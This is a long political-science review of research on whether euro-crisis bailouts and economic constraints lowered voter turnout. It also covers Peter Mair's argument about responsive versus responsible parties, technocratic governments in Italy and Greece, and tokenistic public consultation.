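These results are about countries, while the theory is about what individual voters believe. Steiner and Martin (2012), in *Economic Integration, Party Polarisation and Electoral Turnout*, look to parties to connect the two, arguing that integration discourages voting by narrowing the economic differences between parties. Marshall and Fisher cite evidence that many people think the world economy limits their government. But they also cite a study by Jack Vowles, which found that trade and financial integration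 had no effect on whether people thought it made a difference who was in power. That belief is the closest survey measure of B.

Steiner (2014), in *Economic Globalisation, the Perceived Room to Manoeuvre of National Governments*, tested directly whether voters' views of their government's influence are linked to turnout, using a survey that followed British voters from 1997 to 2001. Britain suited the test because the Labour government had often told voters that global markets limited what it could do, an argument of the kind Wood and Flinders call discursive depoliticization. People who thought globalisation left the government with less influence over the economy were less likely to report voting in 2001. The results suggest that this was because they thought the election mattered less.

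The effect was concentrated among people on the left and centre-left. Steiner had predicted this, because the policies that politicians described as unworkable in a global economy were mostly left-wing ones, such as high taxes on companies and strict protection for workers. Right-wing voters generally did not want these policies anyway. However, we cannot tell from the survey whether some people decided not to vote for other reasons and then justified it by saying that governments are powerless.

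### The bailout countries

The euro crisis allows a clearer test, because outside control began on known dates and only some countries experienced it. Greece and Ireland signed bailout agreements in 2010, and Portugal signed one in 2011. Each agreement required spending cuts and reforms in return for loans. In 2011 the ECB told Spain and Italy to adopt similar measures if they wanted to be considered for help, and Spain amended its constitution to limit deficits and public debt. Spain also borrowed to rescue its banks in 2012, and Cyprus needed a bailout in 2013. Researchers call these formal and informal conditions EU intervention, and they bound whoever won the next election. In 2015 the Greek government accepted new terms after more than 60 per cent of voters had rejected the lenders' previous offer in a referendum.

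Turnbull-Dugarte compared Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain with ten other West European members of the EU. He first made a difference-in-differences estimate from 51 official turnout figures. Before the interventions, turnout in the two groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, it fell by 5.7 percentage points in the five countries relative to the others, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 3 points. The estimate ranged from 4.4 to 7.4 points, depending on which measure of economic trouble he controlled for.

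He then used the European Social Survey, whose interviewers asked people between 2002 and 2017 whether they had voted in the last national election. His main analysis covered 113,953 respondents. After he adjusted for age, education, income, employment and interest in politics, people in countries under intervention were about 5 percentage points less likely to say they had voted. This gap hardly changed when he also adjusted for the budget deficit or unemployment, or when he left out any one of the five countries.

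The survey estimate may attribute to the bailouts some decisions that people made before them. A Greek interviewed in 2011 would have been describing the election of October 2009, seven months before the first bailout, but the analysis may count that person as living under intervention. The official figures do not have this problem, but emigration can distort them, and many young Greeks, Irish and Portuguese moved abroad to find work. Suppose that a district has 1,000 registered voters, 700 of whom vote, and that 40 people emigrate but stay on the register. If 28 of them would have voted at home and do not vote from abroad, turnout falls from 70 to 67.2 per cent without anybody losing faith in elections. Emigration cannot explain the survey results, since interviewers spoke only to people who still lived in the country. Because the two methods have different faults and give similar answers,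 turnout probably did fall by several points.

Turnbull-Dugarte reports that Schraff and Schimmelfennig (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a synthetic control, a comparison country built as a weighted average of real ones. For example, a mix of three parts France to one part Finland might closely match Portugal's turnout until 2010. The gap in turnout between Portugal and the mix after 2010 would then be the estimated effect of the bailout. This gives a better comparison than a simple average of other countries, but if France and Finland did not suffer an equally deep recession, the gap also includes the effect of Portugal's recession.

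### Which voters stayed at home

Turnbull-Dugarte attributes the fall in turnout to better-educated people and those in the centre and on the left. Among people with fewer than eleven years of education, those under intervention were about as likely to vote as those elsewhere. Among people with twelve years, the median, they were 5 percentage points less likely. He also found a significant fall among people who placed themselves at 6 or below on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), but not among those further to the right. His explanation, like Steiner's, is that educated people are more likely to understand how little a new government could change, and that the lenders demanded policies right-wing voters tended to support anyway.

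Turnbull-Dugarte's own figures give only weak support to these differences. A significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another does not prove that the two falls differ, especially when one group is small and its estimate less precise. The proper test is whether the effect of intervention changes significantly with education or with a person's place on the left-right scale, and in his models it does not. By his estimates, the effect at the far right is still about half as large as at the far left. The evidence is better for interest in politics. More interested people lost significantly more of their inclination to vote, which suggests that understanding the constraints played a part.

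Häusermann, Kurer and Wüest (2018), in *Participation in hard times*, studied how constraints on governments affect the link between education and voting. They used the same survey for 28 European countries from 2006 to 2012 and measured constraint by the budget deficit, the interest rate on government bonds, and whether the country was under bailout conditions. In countries with little constraint, the most educated were usually around 10 percentage points more likely to vote than the least educated. Under severe constraint, as in Greece, Portugal, Hungary and Ireland, this gap disappeared. With a deficit of about 10 per cent of national income or more, education no longer helped to predict whether someone voted.

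In the countries that the crisis hit hardest, turnout fell by 8.5 points among less educated people and by 7 points among the highly educated. Häusermann and colleagues find the second drop more puzzling. Less educated people lost more jobs and income, and people with less money and time tend to take less part in politics. The highly educated mostly kept their jobs, so hardship is a poor explanation for why they stopped voting. Häusermann and colleagues argue that highly educated people expected the next government to have little choice over policy, and stayed home out of either calculation or frustration.

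The timing fits this explanation only partly. When Häusermann and colleagues analysed each survey year separately, they found no effect in 2006 (before the crisis), a weak effect in 2008 and a clear one in 2010. In 2012 the effect was no longer significant, although bailout conditions were still widespread and bond interest rates were at their highest. Deficits had begun to shrink by then, so educated voters may have been responding more to the state of public finances than to outside control.

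### Satisfaction with democracy and feeling heard

Häusermann and colleagues also examined whether external efficacy, the belief that government responds to citizens, varied with constraint. Studies of turnout usually have to infer this belief. Where constraint was lowest, people with education beyond secondary school scored 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 10, and others scored 4.6. Where it was highest, the more educated scored 2.8 and the others 3.1. Satisfaction with democracy followed the same pattern, falling from 6.2 to 2.5 among the more educated and from 5.6 to 3.3 among the rest.

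These falls are much larger than the changes in turnout. Many people evidently keep voting after they stop believing that government responds to them, so turnout is a poor measure of how far that belief has fallen. A statistical model predicted these figures for the most and least constrained countries, which also differed in many other ways.

Ruiz-Rufino and Alonso (2017) used the Eurobarometer to study how opinions changed over time. As Turnbull-Dugarte summarises their results, people in the countries under intervention learned more about the EU and its institutions and came to understand that their governments had lost much of their autonomy. Their satisfaction with democracy then fell sharply. This supports the assumption in the voting calculus that voters notice the constraint. But people also saw shops close and jobs disappear, and Turnbull-Dugarte cites later work by Daniel Devine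 as a reason for caution, since changes in how people saw the economy could also explain why they were less satisfied.

### Outside control or the depression

The hardest question in this research is whether the bailouts or the depression lowered turnout, because the countries that lost control of their budgets were also in deep economic trouble. Turnbull-Dugarte accepts that people may have stayed at home because they were angry about cuts or thought the economy was doing badly, whether or not they thought elections offered a choice. He uses the left-right pattern to tell the explanations apart, because hardship would not affect only one side, but that pattern is weak, which weakens his argument. Even a firm finding about the left would have two possible explanations. A Spanish socialist whose party cut public spending might have stayed at home because she thought every party would do the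 same, or because she wanted to punish her own. In the second case, the election would still have been a way of holding politicians to account.

Statistical adjustment separates the effects of unemployment and intervention less well than it seems to. In Turnbull-Dugarte's analysis of official figures, higher unemployment was associated with higher turnout once he allowed for intervention, and the estimated effect of intervention grew to 7.4 points. This can happen when two causes overlap so much that the model cannot sensibly separate their effects.

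Some evidence suggests that personal economic hardship lowers turnout. Braun and Tausendpfund (2020), in *Electoral Behaviour in a European Union under Stress*, analysed interviews with about 30,000 people in all 28 EU countries after the 2014 European Parliament elections. People who had lost a job or income in the crisis were less likely to have voted. Those who thought the crisis threatened their country, even if it had not hurt them personally, were more likely to vote for parties critical of the EU.

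Joblessness alone, however, could not have caused most of the fall. In Turnbull-Dugarte's models, unemployed people were 6 points less likely to vote than people in work. Spanish unemployment rose from about 8 per cent in 2007 to 26 per cent in 2013. If each newly unemployed person became 6 points less likely to vote, that 18-point rise would lower turnout by only about 1 point. A depression could also have lowered turnout by making people who kept their jobs poorer or more pessimistic, and this cannot be ruled out from the available studies. Bailouts and depression together probably lowered turnout by several points, but the share due to the loss of choice is unknown.

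### What voters believe about constraint

If people don't vote because they think their government has no choice, those who believe this most strongly should be the least likely to vote. Studies of individual beliefs after the crisis have not clearly found this. According to Turnbull-Dugarte, Cal Le Gall found that in 2009 people who thought the EU had a major role in their country's affairs were less likely to vote in national elections, but in 2014 the pattern was inconsistent. Under the theory, the link should have been stronger in 2014, because the bailouts came between the two surveys.

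In the conference paper *Citizens' Perceptions of EU responsibility and Electoral Participation*, Le Gall, Van Ingelgom and Dupuy (2022) looked more closely at 2014, using an online survey of 22,072 people in Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The survey asked how far people agreed that the EU imposed most of their country's important decisions. Agreement made no significant difference to whether people said they had voted in the last national election. The estimate is compatible with a fall of at most about 1 point between those who disagreed completely and those who agreed completely. The difference was larger in European elections, at about 3.6 points.

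Yet the more strongly respondents thought that the EU imposed decisions, the more they agreed that citizens in a democracy should have the right not to vote. This is close to the separate evidence that Steiner's argument needs, but someone can feel bound to vote and still think that others may choose not to.

The result on national elections is also weaker evidence against Steiner than it looks, because Le Gall and colleagues adjusted for each person's sense of civic duty, a strong predictor of voting. If constraint discourages people from voting by weakening that sense of duty, the adjustment removes the effect the researchers were looking for. A better test would leave duty out of the turnout model and then check whether constraint predicts duty itself.

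The survey also asked who was responsible for particular policies. People at the end of the scale who thought that the EU dealt with public debt were about 3 points less likely to vote in national elections than those at the other end, who thought that their own government did. This fits the theory, but they were also less likely to vote in European elections, whereas the theory predicts that people who think power has moved to the EU will vote in those.

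### Petitions, boycotts and demonstrations

People who stop voting may stop taking part in politics, or they may look for influence elsewhere. In the conference draft *Mind the Gap!*, McEvoy (2016) examined this using interviews from 2012 with more than 54,000 people in 29 countries. People rated fourteen features of democracy, such as fair elections, a free press and protection from poverty, on how important each one was and how well it described their own country. McEvoy used the difference between the two ratings to measure how far democracy fell short of each person's expectations.

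The size of this gap had no significant effect on whether people voted, but those who saw a larger gap were more likely to sign petitions, join demonstrations, boycott products, contact politicians and work for a party or campaign group. McEvoy estimated that a person with the largest possible gap had a 34 per cent chance of having signed a petition in the past year, compared with 4 per cent for someone who thought her country did much better than she expected. Very few people are at either extreme, so typical differences are smaller.

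McEvoy's measure covers much more than a government's room to choose. A person may see a large gap because judges are corrupt or because the state does little for the poor. The results therefore show that people disappointed with democracy are not necessarily apathetic, but they do not show that bailouts turned voters into protesters. Spain is a suggestive case, because 26 per cent of Spanish respondents in the 2012 survey had joined a demonstration in the past year, compared with 7 per cent across all the countries. But Spaniards had also demonstrated more than most Europeans before the crisis.

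Protest does not fully replace voting. About 70 per cent of McEvoy's respondents said they had voted, but only 20 per cent had signed a petition and 4 per cent had worked for a party or group. People with more education, income and interest in politics were more likely to do all these things, so if voters gave up on elections and turned to petitions and protests, the less privileged would probably lose influence. Older people voted more, while younger people did more of the other activities. Young Spaniards who marched against the cuts but didn't vote were still engaged in politics, though they may have given up on elections.

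### Turnout since the bailouts

Greece's bailout programme, the last to end, finished in August 2018. If outside control lowered turnout, its removal might be expected to raise it again. Official results since 2019 do not show a general recovery:

| Country | Turnout during the crisis years | Turnout since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 56% (September 2015) | 58% (2019), 61% (May 2023) |
| Ireland | 70% (2011) | 63% (2020), 60% (2024) |
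| Italy | 75% (2013) | 73% (2018, for comparison), 64% (2022) |
| Portugal | 56% (2015) | 49% (2019), 60% (2024) |
| Spain | 69% (2011) | 67% (2023) |

Some of these figures are misleading. Portugal's turnout in 2019 was low partly because a new law had automatically registered more than a million citizens living abroad, few of whom voted. Greece held a second election five weeks after the one in May 2023, and turnout dropped again.

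Italy is the most difficult case for the theory. The EU suspended its limits on budget deficits from 2020 to 2023, so Italian governments had more freedom to spend than they'd had for years, yet turnout fell by 9 points. Supporters of the theory could answer that people who stop voting lose the habit. Häusermann and colleagues found that constraint had its strongest effect on younger voters, who had not yet formed a habit of voting, so a crisis could lower turnout for decades. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because the theory would then fit the evidence whether or not turnout recovered.

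Turnout also changed sharply in countries without a bailout. In Britain it fell from 67 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2024. In Germany it rose from about 76 per cent in 2021 to more than 82 per cent in 2025, although the constitution strictly limited government borrowing. The previous coalition had collapsed in a dispute over that limit, and the parties campaigned on whether to change it. Limits on governments need not reduce turnout if voters think the election could change those limits. Greek voters in 2015 could not expect this, because the lenders, not the Greek parliament, decided the terms.

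## Parties between responding to voters and governing responsibly

The Irish political scientist Peter Mair argued that parties across Western Europe were losing the ability to be both responsive and responsible. Voters want a party to do what they ask (responsiveness), but the country also needs it to think about the long term and honour commitments such as treaties and debts (responsibility). Mair expected established parties to govern responsibly while populist parties in opposition responded to voters. Greece faced a more severe version of this problem in 2015, four years after his death, when voters could change their government but not the lenders' terms.

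### Mair's argument

The tension between responding to voters and governing responsibly is an old one. In 1964 the political scientist Anthony Birch called his book on British government *Representative and Responsible Government*. In *Representative versus Responsible Government*, Mair (2009) accepted that governments should be both, but thought the two had become increasingly incompatible. *Fifty years of representative and responsible government* (Flinders and Judge, 2017) discusses the change from "and" to "versus".

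*Responsive vs Responsible* (Karremans and Lefkofridi, 2020) separates responsiveness from responsibility by motive. A government is responsive when it adopts a policy to win or keep votes, and responsible when it acts for reasons unconnected with elections, such as a treaty obligation. By this definition, a minister who cuts pensions because EU rules require it is acting responsibly even if the cut deepens a recession.

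Mair begins with the growth of these outside obligations. EU law overrides national law, so when ministers agree a rule in Brussels, the next government cannot repeal it at home. Karremans and Lefkofridi add that rules in force since December 2011 set clearer limits on spending and debt, with strict deadlines for governments that exceed them. Past decisions also bind governments, which have to pay their predecessors' debts and the pensions they promised.

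Meanwhile, parties have found it harder to know what voters want. For much of the twentieth century, socialist and Catholic parties drew their support from communities with their own unions, churches and clubs. Union officials could tell party leaders what members wanted and explain to members why the leaders had broken a promise. As those communities weakened, party leaders came to rely on opinion polls and focus groups, which can measure voters' anger but don't give leaders a way to persuade them to accept a tax rise.

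Party leaders then moved closer to the state. Mair's *Ruling the Void* (2013) describes parties that live on public subsidies, follow detailed state regulation and treat winning office as an end in itself. They still choose candidates and organise parliament, but they do less to represent people. Mair argues that citizens and leaders each withdraw in response to the other. Citizens lose interest in parties that seem remote, and leaders seek security in public office because voters have become unpredictable.

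Delegation is part of this retreat. Parties used to reconcile competing interests by bargaining over a programme before an election. Mair observes that governments now often reconcile them after the election, by making policy or handing decisions to judges and regulators. In a 2006 article that he later developed into the book, Mair cites Alan Blinder, a former deputy head of the Federal Reserve, who proposed in 1997 that independent experts should decide questions of health and welfare, much as central banks set interest rates.

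If every established party is governing or waiting to govern, opposition has to come from elsewhere. Mair expected it to come from protest movements and populist parties. A party that does not expect to govern, or to negotiate with creditors, can promise to cancel the national debt. *Peter Mair on representative democracy* (Andeweg, 2019) shows how Mair became more pessimistic. In the 1990s he thought democracy was changing, but by 2009 he thought the damage was permanent.

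### Party membership

The decline in party membership is the easiest part of the argument to check. Mair, Ingrid van Biezen and Thomas Poguntke calculated that an average of about 5 per cent of voters in 27 European democracies belonged to a party in the late 2000s. In the older democracies, the average had been about 10 per cent in 1980.

Britain's Conservatives claimed 2.8 million members in the early 1950s, but about 132,000 people were entitled to vote in their 2024 leadership election. Labour had about a million individual members in the early 1950s and 333,000 at the end of 2024. Germany's Social Democrats fell from just over a million members in 1976 to about 357,000 at the end of 2024. These are the parties' own figures, and the early British ones are rough, but the falls are too large for any plausible error to explain.

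Membership can also rise quickly. Labour's more than doubled after 2015, when Jeremy Corbyn ran for leader and won, though many of the new members later left. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, said in December 2024 that it had more members than the Conservatives, and Germany's Left party roughly doubled its membership in early 2025. So people still join parties, but mostly in bursts and often to support a leader, which ties them to a party less closely than a family's decades of membership in a local branch.

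A large membership does not necessarily protect established parties either. In the late 2000s about 17 per cent of Austrian voters were party members, one of the highest shares in Europe, partly because membership had long helped people get public jobs and housing. Yet the populist Freedom Party was already strong then, and in 2024 it came first in a national election with 29 per cent of the vote.

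### Monti and Papademos

In November 2011 the prime ministers of Greece and Italy both resigned, and economists without a parliamentary career replaced them. Investors were demanding about 7 per cent interest on ten-year loans to Italy, and the ECB had already written to the government asking for spending cuts and reforms. Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi lost his majority, and the president asked Mario Monti, a former European commissioner, to form a government. Karremans and Lefkofridi note that Monti appealed to parliament's sense of responsibility when he asked it to support austerity.

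Italy's lower house backed Monti by 556 votes to 61. His government raised the retirement age and restored a tax on people's own homes. The two largest parties, which had spent years campaigning against each other, voted for both measures, so Italians who objected had to look to other parties. In the February 2013 election, the two parties together won 47 per cent of the vote, down from 71 per cent in 2008. The Five Star Movement, which the comedian Beppe Grillo had co-founded in 2009, won over 25 per cent in its first general election. Monti's alliance won about 10 per cent. In *Italian voters are revolting*, the blogger niamh (2013) says this was half the support he had hoped for and treats the result as evidence for Mair's argument. But Five Star also campaigned against corruption and politicians' privileges, so its votes did not simply reflect opposition to Monti.

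In Greece, the prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a second bailout, then dropped it after other euro-area leaders objected. Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, replaced him. Most of Papademos's ministers were politicians from the two main parties and, at first, a small radical-right party, so his cabinet does not meet McDonnell and Valbruzzi's definition of a full technocratic government. In February 2012 parliament approved the bailout terms. In the election three months later, the two main parties together won 32 per cent of the vote, down from 77 per cent in 2009, and the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn entered parliament with 7 per cent.

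In both countries, the established parties supplied the votes for unpopular measures while an economist led the government. If they hoped he would take the blame, they were disappointed at the elections. But the technocrats may have made little difference to the parties' losses. Spain had no technocratic government, yet the combined vote share of its two main parties fell from 84 per cent in 2008 to 51 per cent in 2015. Outside control and a deep recession were apparently enough to cause most of the losses.

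### The Greek referendum

Syriza, a radical-left party, won the January 2015 election by promising to end austerity, and its leader, Alexis Tsipras, became prime minister. After five months of negotiation, he called a referendum on the lenders' latest proposal. The ECB then stopped increasing the emergency loans that kept Greek banks supplied with cash, and the government closed the banks and limited withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the proposal. Eight days later, Tsipras accepted a new programme, worth up to €86 billion, on terms that Turnbull-Dugarte describes as harsher than the ones voters had rejected.

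The next election, in September, complicates what looks like a clear case of voters having no influence. More than thirty Syriza members of parliament had voted against the deal, and some founded a new party that opposed it and was prepared to leave the euro. Syriza won 35 per cent of the vote, almost as much as in January. Voters who wanted to reject the terms could have supported the new party, but it won just under 3 per cent and no seats.

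Polls had shown that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro, but they also wanted to reject the lenders' proposal. The lenders would not let them do both, so no government could have given them what they wanted. This partly excuses Tsipras, but it doesn't remove Mair's problem. The referendum asked only about the proposal. Several European leaders warned before the vote that a "no" could mean leaving the euro, but Tsipras told voters that it would not, so the result did not show which of the two they would rather give up. Turnout fell by about 7 points between the January and September elections, so some of those who felt betrayed may have stayed at home.

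The lending governments also had to answer to voters. Slovakia's government, for example, fell in October 2011 after losing a confidence vote over the euro area's rescue fund. When Greek ministers honoured their obligations, they were also helping other governments respond to their own electorates. The conflict was partly between democracies, which Mair's contrast between voters and outside constraints tends to hide.

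Andeweg also cites Iceland as a case where an obligation overrode voters. Icelanders twice rejected deals to compensate Britain and the Netherlands after the bank behind the Icesave accounts failed, and Andeweg says Iceland reluctantly paid anyway. The case is less clear than he suggests. A European court ruled in 2013 that Iceland had not broken the rules on protecting deposits, so the obligation voters had rejected was disputable, and the sale of the bank's assets covered most of the money. Unlike Greece, Iceland also had its own currency, so its creditors could not threaten to cut it off from the euro.

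### Technocracy and populism

*Will vs. Reason* (Caramani, 2017) argues that populist parties and governments of experts both assume society has a single common interest that can be identified without bargaining between parties. Experts ask people to trust them to find this interest through analysis, while populists equate it with whatever the people want.

Caramani uses two old models of representation to distinguish populism from technocracy. A delegate carries out voters' instructions, while a trustee uses her own judgement and answers for the results later. Populism pushes the delegate model to an extreme, and technocracy does the same with the trustee model. Party government lies between them, because parties offer voters competing programmes but keep some freedom to adapt them in office. Caramani regards both populism and technocracy as hostile to pluralism, because both assume there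 is only one correct answer, which makes an opposition party at best a nuisance.

Technocracy and populism may also encourage each other. If experts make a decision that parties refuse to reconsider, people who disagree with it have a reason to vote for an outsider. If an outsider then promises pensions that the state cannot afford, his opponents have a reason to take pensions out of elected politicians' control. In *Technopopulism* (2021), Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that the two have also merged, as politicians claim both to speak for ordinary people and to have the skills to solve their problems. Mair had noticed something similar in Tony Blair, who said in office that he had never really been a politician.

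Italy fits both accounts. After the 2018 election, two populist parties, Five Star and the League, chose Giuseppe Conte, a law professor with no seat in parliament, as prime minister. In 2021 they and almost every other large party joined a government under Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy stayed out and rose from 4 per cent of the vote in 2018 to 26 per cent in 2022, while Five Star and the League each lost about half their share. Voters seem to have rewarded the one large party that stayed in opposition, as Mair would have expected, though Meloni also gained from the unpopularity of her rivals on the right.

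In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani used surveys from nine European democracies to measure how much people valued expertise, preferred to be led by an elite and disliked politics. They grouped people with similar answers and found separate groups with technocratic, populist and party-democratic outlooks. Technocratic attitudes were widespread and partly overlapped with populist ones.

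These results support Caramani's claim that technocracy and populism are distinct challenges to party democracy. They do not show that one leads to the other, which would require following the same people before and after a government of experts. Some people may also favour experts mainly because they distrust the politicians they can choose from. Consistent with this, DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that Americans supported the Federal Reserve's independence more when they read that the president would otherwise gain power over interest rates.

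### Objections to Mair

Many of the obligations that worried Mair had democratic origins. Greece's elected parliament approved the treaty that created the euro by a huge majority in 1992, and Irish voters approved a treaty on budget discipline in 2012, with 60 per cent in favour. A country that could withdraw from its promises after every election would find few partners. The 1992 vote is a good reply to the complaint that outsiders imposed the euro, but it doesn't fully justify the later bailout terms, which nobody could have foreseen. A Greek who was 20 in 2015 had not been born when parliament voted, and could not have reversed the decision without far more upheaval than her parents faced in making it.

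Andeweg disputes how Mair interprets his evidence. Mair saw people who switched parties as losing interest in politics, but they may be choosing for themselves instead of voting as their parents did. Andeweg also thinks Mair idealised the old mass parties, whose leaders often told members what to think, and questions his insistence that voters must choose between programmes. In many countries, parties had formed two rival blocs by the late 2000s, so voters could judge a government by its results and replace it. Mair acknowledged this but did not think it was enough, because voters were increasingly choosing between teams with similar policies. Greece gives Mair's view some support, because voters punished the governing parties in 2012 but got another government that carried out a bailout programme.

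Responsiveness and responsibility may also reinforce each other. Karremans and Lefkofridi summarise research by Yvette Peters and Jonas Linde, who argue that governments which respond to voters build up goodwill that makes responsible but unpopular decisions easier to accept later. Governments that took office during the euro crisis had no time to build up this goodwill.

Governments' obligations may have grown less than ministers suggest. Karremans and Koen Damhuis compared how left-wing French finance ministers justified their budgets in the early 1980s and in 2012–16. The earlier ministers took full responsibility for both popular and unpopular decisions, whereas the later ones tended to speak on behalf of international institutions, especially when cutting spending. But France was under outside pressure in 1983 too, when it tightened its budget to keep the franc in the European exchange-rate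 system. Part of the change may therefore be in which decisions ministers are willing to call their own, which would fit the research on blame avoidance.

A different objection is that parties are no longer converging. They now disagree sharply about immigration and the EU, which gives voters a clearer choice than they had when Mair was writing. Turnbull Dugarte found in *Politics constrained* that mainstream German parties did not copy the anti-EU stance of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical-right party founded in 2013. Instead, they and their voters became more pro-European, which gave Germans a wider and clearer choice.

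Turnbull-Dugarte, in *The impact of EU intervention on political parties' politicisation of Europe*, analysed 339 manifestos from elections in twelve euro-area countries between 2002 and 2017. The euro crisis led parties to give the EU more space in countries without EU intervention. In countries under intervention, which had lost control of their budgets, parties gave it less, although voters there had the strongest reason to argue about it. Manifestos leave out speeches and television debates, but the pattern suggests that parties avoid subjects on which they can promise little. If voters care most about pensions, party disagreement over immigration does not make up for this.

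Populist parties have also entered government, which is hard to reconcile with Mair's division of labour. Austria's Freedom Party returned to government as a populist party in 2000, years before Mair wrote his paper, and Syriza, Five Star and the League all governed later. Defenders of Mair can reply that such parties become responsible once in office, as Syriza did, and leave responding to voters to others.

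### Which predictions have held

Mair was right that established parties would keep losing votes and members. In Germany, the two largest parties of the post-war period together won 91 per cent of the vote in 1976 and 45 per cent in 2025. Outside control made these losses worse. Karremans and Lefkofridi report research by Ruben Ruiz-Rufino and Sonia Alonso, who found that established parties lost more where lenders had intervened, and that the left lost more than the right. This is consistent with voters abandoning parties that cannot deliver a different economic policy.

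His expectation that citizens would become indifferent has held up less well. Stir to Action's review of the reissued *Ruling the Void* suggests that disengagement may have given way to a "hyper-politics" that is busier than the old mass politics but achieves less. Turnout has kept falling in some countries, such as Italy, but it rose in Germany as the AfD grew. Evidently, many people who had little interest in the established parties were still interested in politics.

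The split between parties that govern and parties that respond has proved unstable. Meloni spent years attacking EU budget rules, but her government cut Italy's deficit from more than 7 per cent of national income in 2023 to 3.4 per cent in 2024, and her party stayed well ahead in the polls. Mair's account implies that she should have lost supporters to a new outsider. Perhaps she kept them because she could still respond to them on immigration, or because the opposition was divided.

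Britain's exit from the EU is a clear case of a government choosing responsiveness over an outside obligation. Britain left in 2020 because 52 per cent of voters had chosen to leave, which shows that a country can withdraw from a very large commitment. But other constraints remained. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and investors sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to step in. Within a month, Truss had abandoned most of the cuts and announced her resignation.

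## Consultation that does not affect the decision

Eight days after Greek voters rejected the lenders' proposal in July 2015, their government accepted harsher terms. Few consultations fail so publicly, but governments often ask for people's views on decisions they have already made or cannot change. Some psychologists expect people to see such decisions as fairer because somebody listened to them, while others expect people to be angrier than if nobody had asked.

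### Voice, influence and tokenism

Voice is the opportunity to express a view to whoever makes a decision, while influence is an effect on the decision. A resident who speaks at a planning meeting has voice, but she has influence only if the council might change its plan because of what people say there. Tokenism means giving people voice without influence.

The term became common in this field through Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, an article by a former adviser to Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein arranged eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result:

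| Rung | Group | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Officials put people on powerless committees to win their support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Officials try to change the participants instead of the programme |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Officials tell people about their rights and options |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Officials ask for opinions but do not commit themselves to using them |
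| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Citizens give advice, and officials keep the right to decide |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Citizens negotiate with officials |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Citizens hold most of the seats on the deciding body |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Citizens run the programme |

At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, residents demanded to know why they had not helped write a proposal for a Model Cities grant. According to an observer whom Arnstein quotes, an official told the 300 people present that the meeting was an example of "participation in planning". He then asked for a show of hands on each part of the proposal.

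Officials can also keep control by limiting what they ask about. Surveys paid for by anti-poverty programmes found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Arnstein points out that most of the women did not know their options, and might have given playgrounds a lower priority had they known free health insurance was possible. A city could therefore build every playground the mothers asked for and still keep the more important choice to itself.

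Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. It ranks formal powers, which are only a rough guide to influence. An official who reads the replies to a consultation may change her mind, while a committee with full control of a tiny budget may have little effect on its town.

### Counterfactual influence

Counterfactual influence is how much a decision would have changed if citizens' input had been different. Suppose councils in two towns, Eastville and Westville, consult residents about a bypass. Eastville's council has a 95 per cent chance of building it if most replies are in favour, and a 90 per cent chance if most are against. In Westville, the chances are 80 and 20 per cent. Residents' influence is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 in Eastville and 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 in Westville. If most replies in both towns favour the bypass and both councils build it, the consultations look equally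 successful, although the replies had little effect on Eastville's decision.

These figures describe the residents as a group. One reply among a thousand has far less influence, just as one vote rarely decides an election.

Nobody can observe what a council would have decided if it had received different replies to its consultation, and changes to its plan are an unreliable guide to whether the replies mattered. A council that intends to close six libraries can propose closing eight and then give way on two. A council that keeps its plan may have been ready to drop it if the objections had been stronger.

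Random assignment gives better evidence of whether public input affects a decision than comparing drafts, checking dates or asking officials what they changed. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of a survey of their constituents about a spending plan. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted than legislators who did not get the results. Researchers can rarely arrange such an experiment, so they usually have to rely on the other methods.

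### Speaking when nothing can change

In the 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who studied how people judge court procedures, distinguished control over a decision from control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision maker. They thought people value the second kind because it improves their chances of getting the result they want. If so, people should not value the chance to speak when it cannot affect the result. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later proposed that people also value being asked for their views because it shows that their group regards them as equal and valuable members. If so, the chance to speak could make a decision seem fairer even when it cannot change the decision.

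In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value having a say even when it cannot change the decision. An experimenter set a target for each of 179 students working on a task. Some students gave their opinion before the target was set, some gave it afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke afterwards judged the procedure fairer than those who had no say, and those who spoke beforehand judged it fairer still. The results support the view that people value having a say both for its own sake and because it might influence the decision.

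In the master's thesis *Voice Content* (Menke 1990), 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They rated the procedure as fairer when their comments could affect the outcome, and also when the decision maker treated them considerately. An official who listens politely may therefore seem somewhat fairer even if she changes nothing in response.

People may not need to speak to see a procedure as fair. *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 students, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but speaking did not. If the same is true of politics, an open consultation could improve a government's reputation even among people who never reply. But students in a short experiment have little at stake and no memory of earlier consultations. These studies also measured how fair people thought a procedure was, not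 whether they felt able to influence government.

### Speaking and then losing

The psychologist Robert Folger named the opposite reaction the "frustration effect", in which people who speak and then lose are more dissatisfied than those who never had a say. One likely cause is disappointment. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* reports that having a voice makes people expect to get what they want, so a consultation could raise hopes that the decision then disappoints.

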